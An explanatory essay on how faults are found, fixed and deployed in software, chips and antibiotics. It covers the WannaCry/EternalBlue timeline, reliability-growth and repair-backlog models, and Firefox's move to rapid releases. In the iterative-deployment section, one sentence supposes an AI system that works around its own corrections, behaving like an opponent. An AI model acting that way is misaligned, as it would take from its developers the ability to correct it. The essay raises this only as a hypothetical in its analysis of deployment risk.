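# Races between fault discovery and system change in software, chips and medicine

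## How a fault is found, fixed and removed

Software, computer chips and antibiotics all go into use before anyone knows everything that will go wrong with them. When a software company learns of a mistake in a released program, it sends out a corrected version. A chip maker that discovers a design error in a processor manufactures a new one or finds a way for software to avoid the faulty part. When a drug no longer cures an infection, doctors switch to another, if there is one. Meanwhile programmers add features, chip designs grow and bacteria evolve, so people are always correcting something that is still changing. Whether they keep up depends on how fast new problems appear and how long each step of the repair takes.

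### Faults, failures and vulnerabilities

A fault is a defect in a design, a program or a treatment that can cause failure under some conditions. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) describes how a fault leads to a failure. The fault causes an error, which is a wrong state inside the system. The error may spread until the system does the wrong thing for its user, which is the failure. Many errors never spread that far. A fault that is not currently causing an error is dormant, as most faults are most of the time.

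A fault is latent, as distinct from dormant, when it is present but the people who could fix it don't yet know about it. A latent fault can be doing harm the whole time.

Only a small share of faults are vulnerabilities, meaning that someone can deliberately use them to break a system's security. An exploit is a working method of using a vulnerability. A patch is a change to a released system that removes or blocks a fault. Security engineers call a vulnerability a zero-day if attackers use it before any patch exists.

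### The stages and four durations

A fault usually enters by accident while people are building the product. It can also enter during maintenance, which Avižienis and colleagues treat as a kind of development with the same opportunities for mistakes, so a repair can introduce a new fault. The fault then stays latent until someone finds it, who may be a friendly tester or an enemy. If the maker learns of it, engineers have to diagnose the problem and write a correction, which then has to be installed on the machines in use.

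*Windows of Vulnerability* (Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh, 2000) divides the life of a software vulnerability into seven states: birth, discovery, disclosure, correction, publicity, scripting and death. In scripting, someone packages the attack so that people with little or no skill can run it, which sharply increases the number of possible attackers. Death comes when hardly any exploitable systems remain or attackers lose interest, sometimes only for a while. In practice, administrators never patch every system, but they do retire old machines. Birth, discovery and disclosure always come in that order, but correction, publicity and scripting can follow in any order, and much of the danger depends on which comes first.

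*Events in a Vulnerability Lifecycle*, from CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates vulnerability reports between finders and vendors, adds a distinction that the older model lacks, between a fix being ready and a fix being installed. Customers who install the software themselves must first hear about the fix and then apply it. A vendor that runs the software on its own servers can install the fix as soon as it is ready, without telling the public.

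It helps to keep four durations apart:

- The time latent runs from the release of the faulty product until someone who could fix the fault learns of it.
- The time from discovery to fix runs from that moment until a correction is ready.
- The time from fix to installation runs until the correction is on the systems in use. It differs from machine to machine, so it is really a spread of times, often with a long tail.
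- The time for an opponent to act runs from the moment an attacker learns of the fault until he attacks with it. This clock can start at any point. An attacker may find the fault himself, steal the knowledge from someone else, or compare the patched program with the old one and see what changed.

A machine is exposed when the opponent is ready to exploit a fault and the machine does not yet have the patch. Security researchers often measure a narrower quantity, the time to exploit, which is the number of days from a patch's release to the first observed exploitation. It is negative when exploitation came first.

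### WannaCry, stage by stage

On 14 March 2017 Microsoft released a Windows patch for a group of faults in the first version of Server Message Block, a protocol that Windows computers use to share files. According to the accompanying notice, *MS17-010* (2017), the worst of the faults could let an attacker run code on a server by sending it specially crafted messages.

The US National Security Agency (NSA) had known about this flaw and used an exploit for it, called EternalBlue, to gather intelligence for more than five years, former employees told the Washington Post in a report that also ran in the Daily Herald as *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*. Some officials discussed whether the flaw was so dangerous that they should tell Microsoft, but the agency kept using the exploit. During those years the fault was a zero-day for the NSA's targets, but it was latent as far as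 repair was concerned, because the people who could have fixed it did not know about it.

After someone stole the tool, the agency warned Microsoft. There seems to be no public date for the warning. Packet Storm's *Fearing Shadow Brokers Leak NSA Reported Critical Flaw To Microsoft* noted that the newspaper's account gave none and that Microsoft would not confirm who its source was. A former official told the Post that the government decided to alert vendors after August 2016, when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published a first batch of hacking tools. The patch came more than five years after the NSA discovered the flaw but, if the official is right, at most about seven months after Microsoft learned of it, and perhaps much less. Any figure for the time from discovery to fix therefore depends heavily on whose discovery it counts.

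A vendor has to sort the reports it receives. Microsoft's *Protecting customers and evaluating risk* (2017) describes how engineers check that a claim is real, then rank it by the threat to customers, the likelihood of exploitation and the time it will take to fix every affected product and version.

After Microsoft released the patch, administrators still had to install it. US-CERT's *Microsoft SMBv1 Vulnerability* (2017), a notice from the US government's computer emergency team, encouraged them to do so on 16 March. The Shadow Brokers published a large set of exploits, including EternalBlue, on 14 April, according to US-CERT's *Microsoft Addresses Shadow Brokers Exploits* (2017). Microsoft found that its updates already covered most of the tools, including EternalBlue and one that used a fault patched in 2008.

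The leak completed the scripting stage in a single day by giving attackers a working tool. With only a description of the flaw, they would still have needed the skill to build one. Criminals seem to have started using the tool quickly. International Business Times' *WannaCry Ransomware Attack* cites the security firm Proofpoint for an earlier campaign, in April, that used the same exploit to make other people's computers mine a cryptocurrency. That campaign may have drawn so little notice because mining does not lock anyone out of a machine.

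On 12 May, 28 days after the leak and 59 days after the patch, criminals released WannaCry, a program that combined EternalBlue with code to spread from computer to computer by itself. It locked people out by encrypting the files on each machine, and demanded a ransom. It affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to *Investigation* (2017), a report by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending auditor, on what happened to the National Health Service (NHS) in England.

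The worm disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services. It locked devices at 34 of them. The other 46 reported disruption but no infection, in many cases because they had shut down email and other systems as a precaution. The worm also infected 595 general practices. Five hospitals diverted emergency patients, and NHS England estimated that the NHS cancelled more than 19,000 appointments.

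Most of the infected NHS devices ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported and had patched in March. NHS Digital, the service's technology body, had sent alerts on 17 March and 28 April asking trusts to install the patch. But NHS Digital could not force trusts to act, and the Department of Health had no formal way to find out which trusts had complied. NHS Digital had assessed security on site at 88 trusts before the attack, and none had passed.

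When WannaCry hit the NHS, a patch generally existed but had not been installed. A minority of machines, however, had no patch available. About 5% of NHS equipment still ran Windows XP, for which Microsoft had stopped releasing patches. Some of these XP systems were built into medical devices, such as MRI scanners, that only the manufacturer could update. Microsoft issued an XP patch immediately after the attack.

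Two other measures could limit the damage without removing the fault. The National Audit Office found that properly managed internet-facing firewalls would have protected a trust whether or not it had patched. On the evening of 12 May, a security researcher activated a kill switch in WannaCry that stopped it from locking devices, but every unpatched computer remained just as vulnerable to the next program built on EternalBlue. Avižienis and colleagues distinguish fault removal from fault tolerance, which means avoiding failure while the fault is still there, and firewalls are a form of fault tolerance.

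### Why installation lags

NHS England thought organisations had mostly failed to keep up good security practice, but there can be good reasons to delay a patch. It may cause a regression, in which something that worked before the change fails after it, and Arbaugh and colleagues thought cautious organisations were right to test first. *Final Publications on Enterprise Patch Management Released* (2022), from the US standards institute NIST, describes how an organisation's business and security leaders often disagree about the value of prompt patching. Two days after the attack, in *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online* (2017), Microsoft called updating a shared responsibility, conceded that it can be a formidable practical problem for customers, and blamed governments for stockpiling vulnerabilities. A former Pentagon official told the Post that disclosure had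 worked, but that no senior figure had said publicly how serious this vulnerability was.

The lag existed well before 2017. Arbaugh and colleagues used incident records that CERT/CC collected from 1996 to 1999 to trace the three vulnerabilities with the most reported incidents. One was in phf, a small directory-lookup program that came with two popular web servers. Its programmers had tried to filter out dangerous input but missed the new-line character, so an outsider could run commands on the server. Jennifer Myers published the flaw on 5 February 1996, and advisories explaining how to correct it followed within weeks. The first attack script appeared in June. Intrusions rose sharply only in August, six months after the correction, and continued until November 1998.

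The other two cases were similar. Attackers kept exploiting a flawed mail server for a year or more, and BIND, the software that translates internet names into numerical addresses, for about six months. Administrators presumably maintained BIND more closely because so much of the internet depended on it. In all three cases a patch was available at least a month before sites reported intrusions, and the researchers concluded that keeping systems up to date would have prevented almost all of them.

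Victims chose whether to report, and picking the three most-reported vulnerabilities favors cases where patching went badly, so the study cannot be used to estimate a typical installation time for the 1990s. It does show that attackers can keep using a fault for years after a fix is public. WannaCry, a far more destructive program, also used a fault that already had a public fix, in its case only weeks old.

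### The same stages in a chip

A chip begins as a design in code, and a fault can enter there much as it does in software, but it is harder to correct once the chip has been made. Before manufacture, engineers check that the design does what its specification says, a step called verification, and can fix an error by editing the code. After manufacture, the maker may need a respin, which is a corrected and remanufactured version of the chip. Once customers have the chip, the maker can sometimes block the fault by updating the processor's internal instructions or asking software writers to avoid the operation that triggers it, though these workarounds often reduce speed. If neither works, someone has to replace the part, and the time from fix to installation can be as long as the remaining life of the machine. Many chip faults involve no attacker and cause wrong results when the triggering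 conditions happen to occur. The fourth duration matters only for faults that an attacker can use.

### The same stages in an antibiotic

The problem with antibiotics is antimicrobial resistance, the inherited ability of microbes to survive drugs that used to kill them or stop their growth. Bacteria acquire it by mutation or by taking up genes from other bacteria. Using the drug then creates selection pressure, because susceptible bacteria die while resistant ones multiply, and the rare trait becomes common. Discovery happens when treatment fails or when a laboratory grows a sample and sees it survive the drug. Diagnosis means working out how the bacteria survive. The fix is a different drug. If no existing drug works, chemists have to find a new compound, companies have to test it in patients and regulators have to approve it. Installation means getting the drug to the people who need it.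 Once doctors prescribe the new drug widely, it starts selecting for bacteria that resist it.

Arbaugh and colleagues made the comparison from the software side, remarking that their life cycle describes a host and its parasites better than it describes a single organism. But the comparison is loose at an important point, because resistance is a change in the pathogen and the drug has no defect. The molecule is the same one that cured patients before, and inspecting it would reveal no mistake to correct. EternalBlue exploited a mistake by Microsoft's programmers, and once a computer has a sound patch, that hole stays closed. A new antibiotic leaves the bacteria's resistance to the old one in place, and in time it may stop working too, even though nobody has altered it. "Time latent" also fits badly, because resistant bacteria may be present in small numbers before the drug is in use or may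 appear only afterwards.

### Iterative deployment

Iterative deployment means releasing AI systems in successive versions and correcting each based on what its use reveals. It relies on users or testers finding a fault, developers understanding it, and the correction arriving before the harm is too great to undo. The histories of software, chips and antibiotics may be relevant because they cover decades of the same process, including long stretches when it ran too slowly. It is less clear which of the three an AI system resembles. Some of its faults may stay unchanged until someone repairs them, like an error in a chip, but a system that could work around its own corrections would be more like an opponent.

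## The arithmetic of keeping up with new faults

Whether correction keeps up depends largely on how the rate of repair compares with the rate of new faults. In the simplest case, nobody changes a program except to repair it, so the number of faults can only go down.

### A fixed pool of faults

Suppose a program has $N$ faults when testing starts, and each has the same chance $\varphi$ of causing a failure in any given week. When a fault shows itself, the programmers remove it at once and add no new one in the process. After they have removed $i$ faults, failures arrive at the rate

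$$\varphi\,(N-i)$$

so each repair lowers the failure rate by the same step. This is the Jelinski–Moranda model of 1972, one of the first of what engineers call reliability growth models. With 100 faults and a weekly chance of 2% each, testers start out seeing two failures a week, and by the time 50 faults are gone they see one. The expected number of failures up to week $t$ is $N(1-e^{-\varphi t})$, and the failure rate halves about every 35 weeks.

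Goel and Okumoto arrived at the same curve in 1979. Jelinski and Moranda had taken $N$ to be a fixed number, but Goel and Okumoto treated the number of failures as random and $N$ as its average if testing went on forever. According to Pai's *A Survey of Software Reliability Models* (2002), the two models are mathematically equivalent, and in almost all basic models of this type the failure rate is proportional to the number of remaining faults.

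Engineers fit such a curve to the failures they have seen and use it to forecast how much more testing they need. In *Software Reliability Theory*, Lyu (2002) gives a typical set of test data, with 11 failures in the first 24 hours, 10 in the next 24 and 3 in the last 24. He also explains why time should be measured by how long the program runs instead of in calendar days, which don't reflect how heavily people use it.

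Two of the assumptions are false. Repairs sometimes add faults and, more importantly, some faults are far easier to find than others.

### Why reliability improves so slowly

Testing lowers the failure rate of a large program more slowly than the exponential decline expected if every fault were equally visible. *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species* (Brady, Anderson and Ball, 1999) cites a review of the bug history of IBM's mainframe operating systems, which found that the chance of a failure on the $t$-th test falls only as $k/t$, for some constant $k$. To halve the failure rate, testers must double the total number of tests they have run.

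Bishop and Bloomfield (1996), in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, give a short argument that explains most of this. Take a fault that causes failures at a rate $r$ per hour of use. The chance that it is still there after $t$ hours is $e^{-rt}$, because its first failure leads to its removal. Its expected contribution to the program's failure rate at that point is therefore $re^{-rt}$. A very visible fault contributes little, since the programmers have almost certainly removed it by then. A nearly invisible one also contributes little, since it hardly ever causes a failure. The worst fault lies in between, at $r=1/t$, and contributes $1/(et)$, where $e$ is about 2.718. No fault can do worse than that, so $N$ faults together have a failure rate of at most

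$$\frac{N}{et}$$

This is a ceiling, which the program reaches only if all the faults have the worst possible visibility at the same moment. The $k/t$ law appears when visibility varies widely. Suppose a program has 50 faults, ten of which each cause a failure every 10 to 100 hours, ten every 100 to 1,000 hours, and so on over five such ranges. Testing removes the faults one range after another, and at any time the next range causes most of the failures. After 1,000 hours, the ceiling implies a mean time to failure of at least 54 hours, while the mean for these faults is about 230 hours. After 10,000 hours, both figures are ten times higher.

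In this example, programmers remove about ten faults between hour 100 and hour 1,000, then need until hour 10,000 to remove ten more. Brady and colleagues reached the $k/t$ law independently, using methods from thermodynamics. They concluded that debugging removes only as many faults as it must for the program to pass its tests, a result they call Murphy's law. The other faults stay until someone uses the program differently. In their own experience as developers, a new tester often finds important bugs quickly in software that a colleague had finished testing.

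The ceiling is the more secure of the two results because it holds for any mix of visibilities, though it still needs a steady pattern of use and an estimate of $N$. Bishop and Bloomfield compared it with several sets of failure data. In an experiment with 31 known faults and random inputs, most times to failure were above the predicted minimum, and the one far below it came from a faulty correction. For Tropico-R, a Brazilian telephone exchange, the mean time to failure was sometimes more than ten times the minimum. It dropped again late in the record, apparently because engineers were installing exchanges at new sites where different usage set off different faults. Bishop and Bloomfield had to guess $N$ for the exchange and took it to be 50% more than the number of faults already known, so this comparison is weaker support than a real forecast would have been.

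### What testing cannot prove

Slow growth limits the reliability that anyone can demonstrate before release. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked out the testing time at NASA for software allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. Such a system fails on average once in 10 billion hours, or about 1.1 million years. Testing ten copies at once would cut the expected wait for a single failure to 114,000 years, and testing 10,000 copies would still take 114 years.

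A growth model predicts the reliability of the repaired program without a full new test, but finding the bugs to repair would still take too long. Butler and Finelli applied such a model to data from an earlier experiment. One program failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on 0.08% after its sixth, and the logarithms of the failure rates lay close enough to a straight line to extrapolate. If the line continued, the program would meet the target after 23 repairs. But at ten inputs a second, testers would need about 340,000 years just to find the 23rd bug. For the other five programs, the figure was between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

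Another possible way around the problem is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and use the majority output. If the versions failed independently, three mediocre ones would combine into a very reliable system. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found that multiple versions failed on the same input far more often than independence would predict. No experiment of feasible length could show that two versions never share a very rare fault.

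The limit applies to extreme reliability in systems that process many inputs. If a system takes only one input a day and testers can run ten a second, testing would take little more than a year. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can put a number on reliability in at least one case that matters for safety, though probably not in all. Testing can show that a program rarely fails but not that it practically never will, so some of the confidence in life-critical systems has to come from other sources, such as a proof or a simpler design.

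### When new faults keep arriving

Most software changes before anyone can find and fix all its faults. Bishop and Bloomfield point out that when a faulty repair or a functional upgrade introduces new faults, the testing time for those faults starts from zero. A single bad repair makes little difference in the long run, because the new fault has soon had as much testing as the one it replaced. But when upgrades come every few weeks, some faults have always had little testing.

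Brady and colleagues made the same change to their model when they applied it to living organisms, in which mutation keeps adding defects and selection removes them. The failure rate then falls as $k/t$ towards a floor equal to the rate at which new defects arrive.

For software, Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, writes the change in the number of latent vulnerabilities as a simple balance:

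change in latent stock = introduction − discovery − removal

Removal here means that a vulnerability disappears without anyone finding it, for example because programmers rewrote the code or the company switched off the machine.

Suppose programmers add 10 faults a week, nobody removes any by accident, and each latent fault has a 2% chance per week of coming to light, so that the average fault stays latent for 50 weeks. The number of latent faults will settle at 500, because people then find 2% of 500, or 10, each week, as many as programmers add. If the number is above 500 it falls, and if it is below 500 it rises. A product that starts with no faults will have about 320 latent ones after a year, and one that starts with 2,000 will eventually drop to about 500.

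Doubling the chance of discovery to 4% would halve the stock to 250, and so would halving the number of new faults. If the chance of discovery stayed at 2% but rewriting and retirement also removed 0.5% of the current latent faults each week, the stock would settle at 400.

The figure of 500 depends heavily on the assumption that all faults are equally easy to find. Suppose instead that half of the new faults have a 20% weekly chance of discovery and the other half 0.2%. The number of easy faults settles at 25 and the number of hard ones at 2,500. The average chance of discovery for a new fault is now five times as high, yet the stock is also about five times as large, and nearly all of it is hard faults. Getting much better at finding easy faults would hardly change the total.

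### A queue for repairs

Finding a fault only moves it from the latent stock to the backlog, where it stays until a programmer repairs it. In Faghani's model, findings that need action add to the backlog and repairs reduce it. The backlog stays under control if, over the long run, these findings arrive more slowly on average than the team can repair them.

Suppose the team in the example can repair 12 faults a week, so it keeps up with the 10 it finds. Then a better tool doubles each fault's weekly chance of discovery from 2% to 4%. There are still 500 latent faults, so findings jump to 20 a week and the backlog starts growing by 8 a week. As the latent stock shrinks, findings fall back towards 10 a week. The backlog peaks at about 120 after 40 weeks, and the team doesn't clear it until week 124, nearly two and a half years after it got the tool.

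The system improves throughout those years. The team repairs 12 faults a week while programmers add 10, so the number of unrepaired faults, latent and known together, drops by two every week. By the time the backlog peaks, the total has fallen from 500 to 420. A growing backlog is therefore poor evidence that programmers are adding faults faster than the team repairs them, at least soon after discovery speeds up. The backlog does become dangerous if attackers can learn of the known faults, or find the latent ones with the same tool, before the team repairs them.

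With a capacity of only 9 repairs a week, the backlog would never clear. In the long run people can find only as many faults as programmers add, so the backlog would grow by one a week with either tool. Faghani writes that if AI multiplies discovery by some factor, stability requires a matching increase in repair capacity or a cut in actionable findings. This holds only while a large stock of latent faults remains. After that, with a constant supply of new faults, repair capacity has to match the supply, and faster discovery only shortens the time that faults stay latent.

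Overload can also cause repairs to be done in the wrong order. Faghani assumes that once a team has more findings than it can sort through, dangerous faults start to wait behind trivial ones. He simulated networks of 260 connected systems with faults discovered at eight times the normal rate, and compared doubling repair capacity with segmentation, which limits how far an intruder can move from one system to the next. In his table for a network with a few heavily connected hubs, 83% of the systems, weighted by importance, end up compromised with segmentation, 66% with doubled repair capacity, and 62% with both, although he writes in the abstract that segmentation can work better than faster repair in such networks. He chose the parameters himself and calls the results qualitative, so they don't measure any real company's backlog or what AI tools now find.

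### Attackers who arrive while faults wait

A backlog of faults is harmless if nobody exploits them. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026; preprint from October) adds a population of attackers that grows around each vulnerability until the defender patches it.

The defender's side is a queue like the one above, but with random timing. Vulnerabilities appear, and the defender discovers each one after a random delay, then patches them in the order of discovery. This randomness makes spare capacity important. The average time from discovery to repair is one divided by the spare patching rate, which is the patching rate minus the arrival rate. If 10 faults a week arrive at a team that can repair 12, the average fault takes half a week to repair after discovery. If the team can repair 10.5, it is only an eighth slower, but the average fault takes two weeks.

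On the other side, attackers find each vulnerability independently at some rate. Every active attacker also attracts others, and exploits the vulnerability at a constant rate, after which he leaves. The attacker growth rate, $g$, is the rate at which one attacker attracts others minus the rate at which he exploits and leaves. If $d$ is the defender's discovery rate, $s$ the spare patching rate, $a$ the rate at which attackers arrive independently and $x$ the exploit rate per attacker, then the expected number of exploits of a vulnerability before it is gone is

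$$\frac{xa}{g}\left[\frac{1}{g}\left(\frac{ds}{(d-g)(s-g)}-1\right)-\frac{1}{d}-\frac{1}{s}\right]$$

provided that $g$ is smaller than both $d$ and $s$. If attacker growth reaches either of them, the expected number is infinite. A defender who patches very fast but discovers slowly is no safer from this than one with the opposite problem. If discovery and patching draw on one budget, and a unit of either costs the same, the best split makes the discovery rate equal to the spare patching rate.

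In the paper's numerical example, 0.8 vulnerabilities appear per unit of time and the defender can patch 1, which leaves a spare patching rate of 0.2. The discovery rate is 0.25. Attackers arrive independently at a rate of 0.4, and each attracts others at 0.4 and exploits at 0.25, so attacker growth is 0.4 − 0.25 = 0.15. This is below both the spare patching rate and the discovery rate, and the formula gives 34 exploits per vulnerability.

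Cosandal and colleagues then suppose that AI speeds up both sides. Attackers arrive and attract one another twice as fast, and the defender discovers and patches vulnerabilities twice as fast, while the rate of new vulnerabilities and the exploit rate per attacker stay the same. Spare patching rises sixfold, to 1.2, because the defender has no extra vulnerabilities to patch. Discovery only doubles, to 0.5. But attacker growth rises from 0.15 to 0.55, since attackers now attract others at 0.8 and still leave at 0.25. Growth now exceeds discovery, so the expected number of exploits is infinite.

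The result depends on what did not speed up. For comparison, the table adds two cases that are not in the paper, calculated with the paper's formula.

| Rates doubled | Attacker growth | Discovery | Spare patching | Expected exploits per vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (paper's baseline) | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 34 |
| Attack and defence, but not new vulnerabilities or exploit rate (paper) | 0.55 | 0.50 | 1.20 | infinite |
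| All (own calculation) | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 34 |
| All except new vulnerabilities (own calculation) | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1.20 | 6.6 |

If every rate doubles, each vulnerability still leads to 34 exploits, but twice as many vulnerabilities appear in the same time, so exploits per unit of time rise from 27.2 to 54.4. If everything doubles except the supply of new vulnerabilities, the defender does much better. An equal speed-up of attack and defence can therefore lead to disaster, no change per vulnerability, or a large improvement, depending on the other rates.

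The infinite case depends on a debatable choice by Cosandal and colleagues to hold the exploit rate fixed, which they did to isolate the other effects. AI that helps attackers gather faster would presumably help them exploit faster too. In this model, a higher exploit rate can even help the defender, because attackers who finish sooner have less time to attract others, but real attackers may well stay and move on to the next machine.

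### An infinite average

The average number of exploits per vulnerability diverges because of rare vulnerabilities that last very long, although each vulnerability in the model has only finitely many exploits. In the doubled case, a vulnerability that survives ten units of time longer than another is roughly 150 times rarer, but the number of attackers grows about 245-fold in those ten units. The rarer vulnerabilities therefore add more to the average than the more common ones, however long the lifetimes being compared.

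The paper's formulas give about 4.3 exploits for a vulnerability with the median lifetime in the baseline and only 0.8 in the doubled case, because the defender now removes most vulnerabilities sooner. A security team that tracked the median would therefore see a clear improvement just as the average became infinite. An average from real incident data would also be unreliable near the threshold, since it would depend mostly on whether one of the rare cases had happened yet.

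Real attacks can't grow forever, because the numbers of attackers and machines are limited. The preprint includes a second version of its model in which attackers gradually lose interest, and the expected number of exploits is then always finite. That number can still be very large, so the threshold is perhaps best read as the point where damage starts to rise steeply.

Cosandal and colleagues did not fit the rates in their example to any real organisation, though their simulations of at least a million vulnerabilities agreed closely with the formulas. In the model, a vulnerability disappears as soon as the defender finishes the patch. That is too optimistic, because machines stay vulnerable until they install the patch, and WannaCry spread through machines that had not installed one that was already available.

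On the other hand, the model treats a vulnerability's lifetime as independent of the attacks on it, so a thousand break-ins are no more likely to alert the defender than one. In practice, a surge of attacks often reveals the fault, which would cut short many of the long-lived cases that make the average infinite. This helps defenders least against a careful attacker, as the NSA was with EternalBlue.

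## Fast software releases and the supply of new faults

In the example with 500 latent faults, programmers always added 10 new ones a week. In real software, the number of new faults depends on how much code programmers change and how many faults they leave in it, and a faster release schedule could affect both.

Faster releases might add faults because each version gets less testing and programmers combine their work more often, so separate changes have more chances to clash. But each release also contains less. If a program starts crashing after an update that changed 1,000 lines, its programmers have far less to search than after one that changed 50,000. They may also be less tempted to include unfinished work, since the next release is only weeks away. *Rapid releases and security*, a blog post about the Firefox web browser, makes this argument and adds that security reviews happened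 earlier and more consistently once they no longer piled up before a deadline.

To find out which effect is stronger, researchers would ideally assign release schedules at random, trace each fault to the change that introduced it, and wait years for latent faults to surface. Counting bug reports is much easier, but the count also rises when more people look for bugs.

### Firefox's switch in 2011

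Mozilla, which makes Firefox, came fairly close to running this experiment. It released Firefox 4 in March 2011, 14 months after version 3.6. Starting with version 5 in June, it released a new version roughly every six weeks. Baker (2011) explained in *rapid release process* that finished features had sometimes waited nearly a year to reach users, but she conceded that some businesses found such frequent change potentially unmanageable.

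Under the six-week release schedule, new code was in use for at least 18 weeks before its general release. It spent six weeks in each of three test versions, used by about 100,000, 1 million and 10 million people in turn.

Khomh, Dhaliwal and colleagues compared 25 versions from the old schedule with 11 from the new one in *Do Faster Releases Improve Software Quality?*, counting small updates as versions. They used automatic crash reports and the bug reports linked to them. Because the new versions had shorter lives, they divided each version's bug count by the number of days until the next release. The two schedules did not differ significantly in bugs reported per day after release or in crashes per day, but with so few versions, the test could have missed a real difference.

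Other measures did change. The table includes figures from a follow-up by Khomh, Adams and colleagues (2015), *Understanding the Impact of Rapid Releases on Software Quality*.

| Measure | Old schedule | Six-week schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Typical running time before a crash | 660 seconds | 360 seconds |
| Median time to fix a bug reported after release | 16 days | 6 days |
| Share of those bugs fixed | at least half in almost every version | less than half in every version |
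| Average bug reports per day during testing | 2.6 | 10.7 |
| Active developers per month | 145 | 227 |

Some of the improvement in repair time may not reflect faster work, because the median covers only fixed bugs. Suppose seven bugs would take 2, 6, 10, 16, 30, 45 and 60 days to fix. The median is 16 days. If the programmers leave the four hardest for later, the median for the other three is 6 days. A Mozilla engineer told the researchers that "the harder ones get pushed out to later releases". Programmers had also had less time to fix bugs in the newer versions when the researchers collected their data, which would lower both the share fixed and the median.

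The earlier crashes are also hard to interpret. Firefox 4 had a new interface and many other changes, and one of the two engineers who answered the researchers' questions thought these explained much of the drop in running time before a crash. The other suspected problems with merging separate branches of the code. The number of developers also rose, so the team changed along with the release schedule.

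A faster repair doesn't necessarily reach users sooner. *Does the duration of rapid release cycles affect the bug handling activity?* (2021) describes a comparison of 72,114 Firefox issue reports in which developers fixed issues faster after the switch to rapid releases but took longer to include the fixes in a release. In *The Impact of Switching to a Rapid Release Cycle*, da Costa, McIntosh and colleagues (2016) found that backlogged issues took priority in the old releases, while issues addressed in the current cycle took priority in the new ones, so an old fix could be left waiting. The 2021 paper also reports that developers of the programming tool Eclipse sorted and fixed bugs faster after moving from yearly to quarterly releases, so the gain in repair speed may not be limited to Firefox.

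People installed new releases sooner under the fast schedule. Firefox 4 took nine weeks to account for half of the crash reports that Khomh and colleagues compared, while Firefox 7 took four. But almost 20% of users, many of them companies, stayed on an old version for a very long time. The fast schedule could leave them running a version that Mozilla no longer repaired, so Mozilla introduced an edition with a slower release schedule.

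### Vulnerabilities in the fast and slow editions

From January 2012 Mozilla maintained two editions of Firefox that started from the same code, which made a better comparison possible. One edition received new features every six weeks. The other, the Extended Support Release, received almost only security fixes for about a year, and then Mozilla replaced it with a copy of the current fast version.

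In *Moving Targets*, Clark, Collis and colleagues counted the vulnerabilities disclosed in each edition up to version 20 in April 2013. Each new fast version added an average of 290,000 lines of code and removed 160,000, so about a tenth of the program changed every six weeks. Updates to the slow edition added about 4,700 lines on average. The fast edition had 465 vulnerabilities and the slow edition had 420, a far smaller gap than there should have been if new code were the main source of known vulnerabilities. All but 45 of the fast edition's vulnerabilities were also in the slow one.

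Only five of those 45 were in code that was new in the version current when they were disclosed. Clark and colleagues concluded that attackers and security researchers need time to learn new code, and that frequent changes keep setting them back. Users had gained little security by avoiding the new features.

This is good evidence that the fast schedule did not immediately cause a large increase in known vulnerabilities. It is weaker evidence about how many faults programmers added. Clark and colleagues had to use disclosure dates instead of discovery dates, and developers often need weeks to confirm and repair a vulnerability before they publish it. Even a vulnerability found on the day of release could easily stay secret until the next version replaced that release. The comparison also counts some fairly new code as shared. When version 17 became the new slow edition, it included everything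 programmers had added since version 10, along with any vulnerabilities in that code.

Vulnerability disclosures across Firefox as a whole rose from an average of 22 per six weeks in the two years before the switch to 30 afterwards, though the figures varied greatly from one period to the next. New features can't explain the whole rise, since most of the vulnerabilities were in older code. More people may have been searching for vulnerabilities. But the faults that programmers added in 2012 could still have been undiscovered when the study ended.

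### The honeymoon effect

Clark and some of the same colleagues had already found signs of a learning period in other software. In *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (Clark, Frei and colleagues, 2010), they examined 700 releases of 38 popular packages, including operating systems, browsers and servers. For each release, they compared the time from release to the first publicly disclosed vulnerability, which they called the honeymoon, with the time from the first to the second.

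Ordinary bug reports are most frequent just after a release and become rarer as programmers remove the easy bugs. But in 431 of the 700 releases (62%), the wait from release to the first disclosed vulnerability was longer than the wait from the first to the second. The median honeymoon, the time from release to the first disclosure, was 110 days. The first wait would be longer only half the time if people disclosed vulnerabilities at a steady average rate, and less than half the time if they quickly found the easy ones.

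Clark and colleagues thought familiarity was the main reason attackers found the second vulnerability faster than the first. An attacker has to learn how a program works and build tools to examine it, and can reuse that knowledge and those tools to look for a second vulnerability. The first discovery may also draw other attackers to the same program. In 77% of cases, the first vulnerability also affected an earlier version, so it was in code that had been available for longer. When the first vulnerability was new in that release, the honeymoon (the time from release to the first discovery) was almost twice as long relative to the wait for the second.

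The effect is smaller than the median of 110 days may suggest. About a fifth of the first vulnerabilities were already public when the release came out. Clark and colleagues left these out of the main figure. Including them reduces the median to 83 days and makes the two waits about equal. The 700 releases are also not independent, since one vulnerability can affect many versions of the same program. The delay between discovery and disclosure lengthens the first wait for new code, but not necessarily the gap between the first two disclosures, so part of the apparent learning time may be the time it takes to report and repair a vulnerability.

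### When AI shortens the learning

If an AI system can work through an unfamiliar program in hours, the part of the honeymoon that comes from attackers having to learn the code could nearly vanish. Attackers would find faults in a new feature soon after its release, and frequent changes would no longer slow them down much. The delay between discovery and disclosure would remain in the data, but it gives no protection against an attacker who keeps the discovery secret.

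Developers can use the same tools, with the advantage that they can examine a change before anyone else sees it. Firefox's developers would have to do so very early, because the browser's code is public throughout its 18 weeks of testing. An attacker can therefore study a feature long before most users have it.

The main effect of losing the honeymoon would be that people find faults sooner, because rewriting code removes few faults in the meantime. The figures in *Moving Targets* imply that Mozilla removed roughly 3.6% of the browser's code with each version. If every line were equally likely to be removed, the average line would last more than three years, about ten times the median honeymoon. With or without AI, attackers will usually have time to learn new code before programmers replace it.

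### More code from AI tools

Mozilla mainly began releasing code more often, whereas AI coding tools increase the amount of code to release. So even if programmers leave no more faults in each change than before, they will add more faults in total.

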